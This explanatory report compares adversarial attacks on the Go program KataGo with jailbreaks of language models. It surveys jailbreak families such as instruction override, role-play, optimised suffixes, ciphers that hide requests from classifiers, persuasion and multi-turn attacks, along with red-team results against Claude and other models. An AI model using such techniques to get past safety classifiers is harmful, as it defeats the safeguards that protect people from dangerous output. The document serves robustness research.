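An expert on the team analysed a typical game against the patched program. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move, because the adversary opened badly. KataGo's ring of stones could still escape until the adversary's move 189, and someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a way to save it. In most such games, the estimate from KataGo's network stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

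David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the error comes from how information spreads through the network. As information travels around a ring, the network may count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety. Wang and colleagues tested positions in which changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but barely affected the score or the best next move, and found that KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so these inputs are off-distribution and the network had little chance to learn about them.

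A human expert can also understand the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong program, at 100,000 visits each.

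The adversary was a poor player. A team member new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and after more than 2,300 games on KGS it ranked at about novice level. This gave the researchers the cycle they had been looking for, in which the adversary beats the program, the program beats people, and people beat the adversary. It also means that the losing move was not a shared error.

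The expert examined games from different stages of the adversary's training, always against the same four versions of KataGo, and found no consistent strategy in the early ones that a person could understand. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was surrounding large groups while leaving many of its own stones in atari. Rings became its main strategy at about 270 million steps, and it beat KataGo consistently at 4,096 visits only towards the end, at about 500 million. Since KataGo was unchanged, the attack became easier to understand because the adversary had trained for longer and against stronger opponents. Someone who saw only an early attack and a late one could easily have attributed the change to KataGo.

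### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training. About 0.08% of its practice games started from positions he had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new network that used search. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

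Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence with newly trained adversaries. The last column of the table gives the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train its victim. The first two rows are results from Wang and colleagues, for which Tseng and colleagues later estimated the computation.

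| Defence | Attack | Adversary's win rate, by victim's visits | Share of victim's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original cyclic attack | 97% at 4,096; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2023) | Retrained cyclic attack | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Cyclic attack with a nearly fixed shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
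| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Cyclic attack with larger rings | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Adversary from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Fresh "atari" attack | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Fresh "stalling" attack | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
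| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

KataGo's December 2023 network had trained for a year on hand-made ring positions. The gift attack got around this training by not using rings. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two, as if it could then take one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary uses the extra time to rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo.

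In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which formed larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games even when KataGo played at 65,536 visits. Training it took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one V100 graphics chip). KataGo's training had taken an estimated 41,511 GPU-days, so an attacker who already had the older adversary needed less than 1% as much computation.

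Tseng and colleagues also tried to exhaust the possible attacks through nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its ordinary strength. In every round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it also held up well against all the earlier ones.

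The adversary from the ninth round, which no victim had trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the victims to stop them took 282. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy", but the victims remained vulnerable to attackers that adapted.

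The atari attack came from an adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring held together by bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a narrow gap. If the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner connects the stones by playing at the other. In the losing position, the adversary threatens to split a joint, the victim connects it as usual, and that move fills the ring's last safe liberty. The victim should instead have captured one of the many stones the adversary had left in atari.

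KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) suggest that this might matter because a ring of stones can be larger than the area such a network processes at once, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. They therefore trained a new transformer-based program, which won two of three games against professionals.

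The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The table lists the adversary's training compute as 467% of the transformer's, mostly because the transformer had received only 563 GPU-days of training. The adversary had inherited 2,223 GPU-days of work on KataGo and needed only 409 more. Since convolutional networks were not the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training. A program that plays only against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose a mistake.

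### Three definitions of robustness

Robust accuracy has no direct equivalent in Go, because the adversary can make any legal move and doesn't have to stay within a small distance ε. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three definitions of robustness, and how much the defences achieved depends on which one is used.

A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently and deliberately get a much better result by taking over from it at chosen moments. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game chooses those moments, because the person can't be expected to know when the program is about to fail. But the person must choose moves without hindsight.

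The word "deliberately" excludes lucky escapes. Beginners at Go often capture stones that were already harmless, which may break up a trap they hadn't noticed. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an early, weak version of KataGo. It made so many unnecessary defensive moves that one version of the attack worked less well on it than on stronger networks, though it apparently didn't evaluate the danger any better.

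A human-robust program, by definition, fails only where people would fail too. None of the programs met this standard. Tseng and colleagues judge that even an amateur could almost always avoid the losing moves.

*Training-compute robustness* is the cheapest training that produces a successful adversary. For a program π and a level p, it can be written as

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\big\{\,C(T):\ \Pr[\pi_T\text{ beats }\pi]\ \ge\ 1-p\,\big\}$$

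Here T is a way of training an adversary π_T, 𝒯 is the set of methods the attacker might use, and C(T) is the computation T needs. The adversary must not use more computation per move than π. With p at 50%, the adversary must win at least half its games. Dividing by the computation used to train π gives a relative score, which is at most 100% when p is 50%, because an attacker can always train a second copy of π and win half the time.

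Nobody can try every training method, so the experiments give only upper limits on the relative score. At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network's score is at most 9%, because an adversary with that much training won 56% of games. The transformer's 467% is not a useful limit, because training a copy of the transformer would have taken only 100%.

Judged by the computation needed for a successful attack, the defences probably helped. In 2022, an early version of the cyclic adversary won about 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the program with the passing patch, after roughly 750 GPU-days. That was about 3.5% of KataGo's computation by the later estimate. The adversary that won 75% against the May 2024 network had used 3,671 GPU-days in total, or 9%. Some of that was used to beat older networks and may have been unnecessary, so the real increase could be smaller.

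*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's win rate against an adversary rises as the program searches more before each move. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues measured how quickly each program's win rate rose against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. A robust program's win rate against an adversary should rise at least that quickly.

The victim with nine rounds of training was robust in this sense to the atari attack but not to the adversary from the ninth round. Increasing the victim's search eightfold, from 512 to 4,096 visits, lowered the atari attack's win rate from 81% to 4%. Increasing it sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, lowered the ninth-round adversary's win rate only from 59% to 42%.

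More search generally helps the victim, but adversaries can partly compensate. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games lost by a victim with 1,600 visits with 25 lost by a victim with 10 million. The average number of moves between the victim's last chance to win and the capture of its ring was 6.4 in the first group and 8.4 in the second, so the trap lay further ahead when the victim searched more. In a separate test, they gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five lost positions, and it still chose a losing move every time.

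### Did the attacks move towards human mistakes?

The Go attacks don't show a clear trend towards ordinary-looking play, intelligibility or shared error.

The victims kept making mistakes that people would not make. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size and position of the rings and especially the shape of the group inside. In the second round the inner group was very large, in the seventh and eighth it involved local fights over repeated captures, and in the ninth it settled into a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences barely matter to people. Anyone who knows how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat them all, by capturing the inner group before the ring falls. The victims, however, had to learn the variations more or less one at a time. The non-cyclic gift attack also relied on a mistake unlike a human one, because a person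 would not offer the gift.

The researchers, who included a strong Go player, made these judgements themselves. They had people play against the original adversary, but not against each new one. Still, the remedies are so simple that a formal test would be unlikely to reverse the conclusion.

It is less clear whether the attacks became more intelligible. Pelrine tried to repeat several of them by hand, with these results:

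- **Gift attack:** He could make it work against the December 2023 network at 1 visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.
- **Cyclic attack with a nearly fixed shape:** He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the same network at 512 visits, and the win involved a double threat that the adversary itself did not seem to use.
- **Cyclic attack with larger rings:** He beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.
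- **Cyclic attack on the vision transformer:** He found this the easiest of the four, even at 65,536 visits.

The gift attack can be explained in a few sentences, but it is hard for a person to repeat. The victim has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not search far enough to find the reply that punishes it. To set this up, the attacker must balance how attractive moves look all over the board, which an adversary program can do more precisely than a person. A cyclic attack only requires controlling the area around the ring.

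The order of these results does not match the order of the defences. The December 2023 network was vulnerable to two cyclic attacks, one very hard to repeat and one fairly easy. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only one of the two adversaries, they might have drawn opposite conclusions about whether patching makes attacks more intelligible, depending on which one they trained.

The attacks did not start to look much like ordinary play either, although nobody measured this with a metric like perplexity. The atari attack uses a shape that appears in many normal games, but it leaves an abnormal number of stones open to capture. The stalling attack begins with several passes, which no serious player would make in the opening.

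How much an adversary's attacks vary may be a better clue to robustness than how natural they look. The original adversary won with rings that varied a good deal, while the one that beat the December 2023 network 65% of the time formed nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training on ring positions had left the network with fewer weaknesses, so the adversary needed a more precise attack. But they also suggest that the adversary may have settled on this shape by chance. The adversary with larger rings later beat the same network too.

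Attacks required more resources, and some stopped working when the victim searched more, but the successful ones still exploited mistakes that a beginner could avoid. A program can therefore become somewhat more robust without its failures becoming more humanlike. This doesn't refute the idea that a fully robust program would fail only in natural ways, because none of the defended programs came close to being fully robust.

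### The effect of an adversary's starting point

The kind of attack the researchers found also depended on where training began. Training an adversary from scratch is slow, so Tseng and colleagues usually started from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an adversary from earlier in training. Most of their runs began with the original cyclic adversary or one of its descendants, and these runs produced more cyclic attacks.

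The gift and atari attacks started from a much earlier checkpoint, deliberately chosen from before the original adversary had learned to use rings. The gift attack was new. The atari attack ended up using rings, but it also still left many stones in atari, as the earlier adversary had. Wang and colleagues found the weakness created by the passing patch in a similar way, by starting an adversary from an early version of KataGo's own network.

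So the frequency of cyclic attacks after patching partly reflects the researchers' choice of starting point. The starting point can't explain all of them, because the atari adversary learned to use rings after starting from a checkpoint that did not use them. But a tally of the published attacks would reflect the tendencies of one family of adversaries as well as KataGo's remaining weaknesses.

An attack's starting point may affect how well it works against a program that searches more. The gift and atari attacks both started from the early checkpoint, and both failed at high visit counts. Several attacks from later checkpoints kept working. The stalling attack was an exception. It started from the fully trained cyclic adversary, but its win rate still fell to 5% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had expected it to do better. They suggest that the order of opponents in training, the amount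 of computation and chance may all have mattered.

Failed attacks are hard to interpret because an adversary can improve suddenly after a long period of little progress. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that beat KataGo even when KataGo used a lot of search. The atari adversary's progress had levelled off when its training ended, but more training might have led to a similar jump. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight of the nine did badly against their victims at 16 visits or more. Those victims could have seemed robust, but the ninth-round adversary later beat them all.

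### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest that these studies attacked, so their win rates describe older versions of KataGo. KataGo's training page announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and the May 2026 release notes added experimental support for training transformers. The ratings on the training page come from games between KataGo networks, which can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. Judging by the earlier experiment, a switch to transformers would not by itself fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues also mention another group's network, which combines convolutions with a transformer. It handled ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but still made mistakes on some of them.

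People can also beat KataGo without such traps if they get a big enough head start. According to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. In the deciding game, Shin received two handicap stones and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights, built up territory steadily and won by 11.5 points. Pelrine had used the ring trap to beat an older KataGo-based program after giving it nine handicap stones.

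## How have jailbreaks changed from one model generation to the next?

People were breaking language models with ordinary language before researchers published the nonsense suffixes of 2023, and attackers still use unreadable text against recent models. These facts conflict with a popular account of jailbreaks, which resembles the one about image classifiers. In that account, the first attacks on language models were strings of nonsense, developers trained their models to resist them, and attackers now have to argue, flatter or tell stories in ordinary language. If the account were right, the change could look like progress.

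### When the families appeared

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. It mainly covers prompts that people write, so the table below also includes attacks that programs generate. The dates are those of early research papers.

| Family | How it works | Can a person read it? | Early papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions | Yes | November 2022 |
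| Role-play | Gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which its usual rules supposedly don't apply | Yes | August 2023 |
| Optimised suffix | Adds a string, found by a search algorithm, that makes a refusal less likely | Usually not | July 2023 |
| Encoded text | Hides the request in a cipher or another code that the model can decode | Not without decoding it | July and August 2023 |
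| Automated rewriting | Has a second language model reword the request, often in response to refusals | Yes | October and December 2023 |
| Persuasion | Appeals to authority, evidence, emotion or obligation | Yes | January 2024 |
| Multi-turn conversation | Starts harmlessly and approaches the forbidden request over several messages | Yes | April 2024 |

Papers often describe jailbreaks after people have started using them. The role-play paper of August 2023 analysed prompts that users were already sharing online. Such prompts had begun to circulate soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so readable attacks came first. Two families of unreadable attacks followed in mid-2023, and then several other readable families. The short history of jailbreaks in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also puts role-play before attacks that disguise a request through its format, such as pictures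 built from keyboard characters.

Readable and unreadable attacks coexist partly because they exploit different weaknesses. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) distinguish two weaknesses, following Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). The first is that developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing seems unhelpful. Role-play and persuasion mostly work this way. The second is that a model learns to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may decode a cipher correctly but fail to recognize that it should refuse the decoded request.

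If a developer extends safety training to ciphers and changes nothing else, attackers will drop ciphers, and nearly all the jailbreaks that still work will be in ordinary language. The model is more robust to ciphers but just as easy to persuade as before. A change in the mix of successful attacks can therefore reflect which weakness the developer fixed first.

An attack's family is also a poor guide to how it looks. Giarrusso and colleagues put paraphrases in the same family as ciphers because both change the surface of a request to avoid recognition, but a paraphrase reads like ordinary prose. Attackers also combine families. Shida and colleagues tested combinations of familiar, readable techniques on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. One technique alone succeeded for one of the seven kinds of harm they tested (14.3%), and adding a second raised this to five (71.4%).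 With only seven kinds of harm, these rates are a rough measure, but the increase is large.

### A set of 28 jailbreaks, most of them ciphers

If attackers had given up on bizarre text, we would expect to see little of it from experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, collected 28 jailbreaks to measure how much each one impairs the model. Fifteen came from outsiders through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, five from expert red-teamers at the British and American government institutes for AI safety, and eight from published work.

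Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers. These include 14 of the 20 from the bounty programme and the institutes and five of the eight published ones, so old academic attacks don't explain the high number. Nine of the 19 are not purely bizarre, because they also give the model a persona or try to override its instructions in readable text.

The red-teamers had good reason to use ciphers, because many were attacking a model protected by classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. A cipher may hide text from a classifier while leaving it readable to the model.

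Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests and three Claude models. Most failed nearly every time. The exceptions included both readable and unreadable attacks:

- Some complex ciphers got past the classifier for 52% to 92% of requests, though they also cost the model about a third of its accuracy.
- A readable attack built around a fictitious official setting reached 84% on two of the three models.
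- Boundary Point Jailbreaking, published in February 2026, reached 92% to 100%. It uses a search algorithm to find strings that an attacker puts in front of a request.

Zhu and colleagues call Boundary Point Jailbreaking the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is closely related to the optimised suffixes of 2023, so the most effective attack in the set belongs to a type that attackers are commonly thought to have abandoned.

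These numbers don't measure the share of ciphers among all jailbreaks, because Zhu and colleagues chose the 28 to cover many techniques, and a bounty programme attracts people who want to beat one company's defences. A set from users who share prompts on a forum might contain far more role-play. The set still shows that skilled attackers kept inventing unreadable attacks after persuasion and multi-turn conversation had become well known.

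Greater capability may make such attacks more useful. A model has to decode a cipher before it can answer, and weaker models often can't. Zhu and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to harmless biology questions and compared the models' accuracy with and without them. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. A check of the transcripts found that Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Each new generation can read more kinds of strange text, which might give attackers more ways to hide a request unless safety training keeps pace.

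### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study mentioned at the beginning, allows a comparison across three Claude releases: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newest, Fable 5.1. Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence wrote the study and used the institute's own open-source attack software.

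Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. In most of the attacks, a second language model without safety restrictions reworded each request. There were four kinds of attack:

- **One-shot persuasion:** the attacking model rewrites the request once, using appeals such as authority or a hypothetical situation, and never sees the reply.
- **Iterative refinement:** it reads each refusal and tries again, up to 12 times.
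- **Tree search:** it writes several versions, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones further.
- **Fixed transformations:** a program applies one of six ready-made changes to the request, with no feedback.

A fast automatic scorer flagged possible successes. Five language models from different companies then judged the flagged replies, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five rated the reply harmful.

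| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Iterative refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Fable 5 was more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 was less robust than either. Nearly all of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 comes from persuasion, which succeeded 597 times against Fable 5.1 and 235 times against Opus 4.8. Tree search succeeded 685 times against Fable 5.1 and 667 times against Opus 4.8, a difference small enough to be chance. Both attacks worked less well on Fable 5, where persuasion succeeded only 33 times and tree search 393 times. Persuasion accounts for about two thirds of the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

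Across the two methods that Franco ran in full on all three models, total successes tripled from 426 against Fable 5 to 1,282 against Fable 5.1. Both methods became more effective, but one-shot persuasion improved far more, so its share of the successes rose from 8% to 47%. Its share against Opus 4.8 was 26%. An observer who saw only the successful attacks and followed the popular story might mistake the rise for a sign that Fable 5.1 had forced attackers to rely on plain persuasion.

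The study compares how often two attacks, persuasion and tree search, succeeded on three releases. Both attacks use ordinary language against every model, so the study can't show whether jailbreaks became more natural. If anything, it shows that a newer model can be much easier to break by persuasion than an older one, while being about as resistant to tree search, which takes more work.

Franco concludes that the surviving attacks rely on framing rather than disguise, because the six fixed transformations succeeded at most 0.17% of the time. But those six include readable attacks, such as role-play and an encyclopaedia-style framing, as well as ciphers. The more successful attacks were also readable, but a language model had written them separately for each request. They may therefore have worked better because they were tailored, rather than because they used ordinary language. A fair test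 would compare tailored ciphers with tailored arguments.

### How firm is the result for Fable 5.1?

Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, and Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model. Both attackers are Qwen models of similar size, but if the newer one writes better arguments, Fable 5.1 would look less robust than it is.

Franco gives two reasons to think that a better attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. A better attacker should improve all the attacks by roughly the same factor, but persuasion improved far more than tree search. It also shouldn't make a model look safer, yet tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1. The second reason is fairly good, but the first is weaker. One-shot persuasion depends entirely on the quality of a single message, while tree search can recover from a poor first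 draft, so better writing could help persuasion more. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its size uncertain, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the matter.

The models also differed in how often they replied. Across the two attacks, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates using only the attempts that got an answer.

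| Success rate among answered attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

For tree search, most of Fable 5's advantage disappears, so Franco attributes that advantage largely to the model not replying. For persuasion, the gap remains. The second table is useful, but it is not a better measure of robustness than the first, because an attacker who gets no reply has still failed. The answered attempts also differ from model to model. If Fable 5 didn't reply to obviously harmful requests, the attempts it answered would include a larger share of the most convincing ones.

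The ranking of the two weaker models also depends on how many of the five judge votes are required. Opus 4.8 comes out slightly less robust than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but the order reverses if three or more are required. Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold.

A single ranking also hides large differences between subjects. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% succeeded, while the two Fable models resisted almost all of these attempts. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

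### Results by family for other models

To test the popular story directly, researchers would need to attack several generations of one developer's models with every family of jailbreak, adapt the attacks to each model, and report the success rates for each family. None of the 2026 studies discussed here does all of this. Rates from separate papers can't be combined to fill the gap, because scoring methods differ too much. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found that attacks in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time by one scoring method and 2.7% by another.

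The industry consortium MLCommons has published results by attack family for a single point in time. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent single-message attacks to eight models with downloadable weights. The models gave unsafe replies to plain harmful requests 11.08% of the time, and to the same requests with a jailbreak 18.65% of the time. The two families with the highest average success rates were one that uses role-play and ready-made templates, and one that wraps the request in another format or schema.

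The result for role-play shows that ordinary language still works, but the benchmark doesn't settle whether it works better than disguising the request. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. One is that the models failed to understand the transformed requests, which would not be a sign of robustness. They also had to leave out an attack based on framing and deception because of a problem with the automatic scoring. The benchmark doesn't show a trend yet, because they intend this version as the baseline for later ones.

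Three other studies compare older and newer models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) scores models out of 100 on their resistance to jailbreaks. The score is the average of three tests. One uses manipulative instructions and role-play, another uses ciphers, and in the third a language model rewrites the attack after each failure.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Change |
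|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 51.4 | GPT-5: 90.2 | +38.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 70.5 | Claude 4.5: 98.5 | +28.0 |
| xAI | Grok 3: 47.4 | Grok 4: 73.2 | +25.8 |

All three developers' models improved a great deal. OpenAI's average across the three tests rose by more than 33.3 points, the most that a single test could add, so its models must have improved on at least two tests. Only one test uses ciphers, so GPT-5 must also have resisted at least one kind of readable attack better than GPT-4o did. The gains at Anthropic and xAI are small enough that a single test could account for them. Deniz and colleagues caution against generalising from one type of attack to another. Across the models they tested, the gap between a model's best and worst category within a jailbreak test averaged 47.0 points.

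In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a comparison over time. They combined 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods, including role-play, code-based disguises and multi-turn conversation, and tried the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a model family. The paper plots each method separately but doesn't analyze whether success fell less for readable methods than for disguised ones.

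The decline is also a flawed measure of robustness, because developers of later models had time to learn about the attack methods and nobody adapted the attacks in response. When a method needed a model to help build its attacks, Huang and colleagues used Llama 2 or GPT-4o mini for all the targets. In the Go experiments, a defended program could beat every adversary it had trained against and still lose to a new one.

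Adding new attacks can reveal weaknesses that such averages miss. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. Many of these attacks mix readable framing with encoded text, so they are neither clearly natural nor clearly bizarre. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or hacking.

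Timm and colleagues' results for successive models differ by developer. They found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, or for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of jailbreaks in the red-teamer's set that worked for biology fell from ten to zero, but in the other four fields it stayed about the same or rose. They withheld the names of the techniques, so readers can't tell which families of techniques stopped working. They also excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, such as the tree search that succeeded in about 5% of Franco's attempts against Fable 5.

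Success rates for multi-turn attacks are even harder to compare across model generations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, does not compare published rates, because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits and stopping points. *Automating Deception* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, running the same attacks with and without the earlier turns of a conversation. Including those turns raised success against GPT-4o by an average of 12.10 percentage points and also raised it against the GPT-5 series. Attacks that included them succeeded only 1.35% of the time on average against Claude 3 Haiku, even though that model is more than a year older than GPT-5. For requests for offensive content, however, including the earlier turns lowered success against GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini.

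Attackers sometimes don't have to change anything when a new model generation comes out. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field. One of them was a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without modification.

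## Does the change come from the model or from the way it is attacked?

The jailbreaks researchers collect depend on the target model, how they attack it, what filters surround it and what they count as a success. If this year's jailbreaks read more naturally than last year's, a change in any of these could be the reason, and the target model may not have changed.

### Attackers that write only fluent text

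In many recent studies, including Franco's tests of three Claude models, a second language model writes the attacks. Language models learn from human text, so their attacks usually read like human text, whatever the target. Researchers often strengthen this tendency on purpose. When they train an attacking model π by trial and error, a typical objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

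Here R(y) is a score for how harmful the target's reply y is. The second term measures how far the attacking model's writing differs from that of an ordinary language model, π_ref, and β sets the weight of this penalty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes adding such a term to avoid gibberish as common practice. *Active Attacks* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty to keep prompts "natural and comprehensible".

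Suppose a nonsense prompt scores 0.9 for the reply it gets and loses 0.5 to the penalty, while a fluent prompt scores 0.6 and loses 0.1. The totals are 0.4 and 0.5, so training favours the fluent prompt even though the nonsense one works better. Someone who saw only the finished attacks might think the target resists nonsense.

Searches that build a prompt token by token can have a similar bias. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *AutoDAN* that a search that had to keep its text readable arrived at strategies people already used by hand, with no change to the target models. In Go, the adversary's starting point similarly influenced which traps researchers found.

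### Searches that need the model's weights

The search behind the nonsense suffixes of 2023 uses gradients, so it needs the target's weights. Companies keep the weights of their leading models private, so researchers can't run the search on those models directly, though they can optimise a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one. If they move from open models to closed ones, they will probably find fewer nonsense attacks, even if the closed models are no more robust. Some searches for strange strings still work without the weights, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking did against deployed safeguards.

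A search can also fail when the weights are available. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used two existing searches to try to make three models produce toxic text. The better search succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% on Vicuna, which had some. Carlini and colleagues also tested the searches on problems for which brute force had already found a working input. The searches failed on those too, so the low rate on Vicuna may reflect weak searches rather than a robust model.

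A month later, other researchers published the gradient search that produces nonsense suffixes. In the tests by Jain and colleagues described earlier, it succeeded 79% of the time on a version of Vicuna. The two tests had different goals, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the better search probably explains much of the difference. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents doing automated research produced token-level attacks stronger than those from more than 30 earlier methods. The rarity of such attacks may therefore partly reflect weak search. Gradient masking similarly misleads testers of image classifiers.

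### What a filter does to the mix

Many chatbots have an input filter, a program that checks each prompt before the model sees it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences of this general kind on six models with downloadable weights. It used 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, with techniques such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The table compares its results for three of the defences with what earlier papers reported or proved for nonsense suffixes.

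| Defence | Nonsense suffixes (earlier papers) | Fluent jailbreaks (2026 audit) |
|---|---|---|
| Block prompts with high perplexity | Nearly 90% of the strings have a perplexity above 1,000 | No detections in 3,000 checks |
| Change characters at random and take a majority vote over several copies | Success falls below 1% when 10% of the characters change | Average success 15.17%, against 13.33% with no defence |
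| Delete text from the end and check what remains | Proven to expose the plain request if the suffix is short enough | Average success 13.16%, whether the defence deletes 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt |

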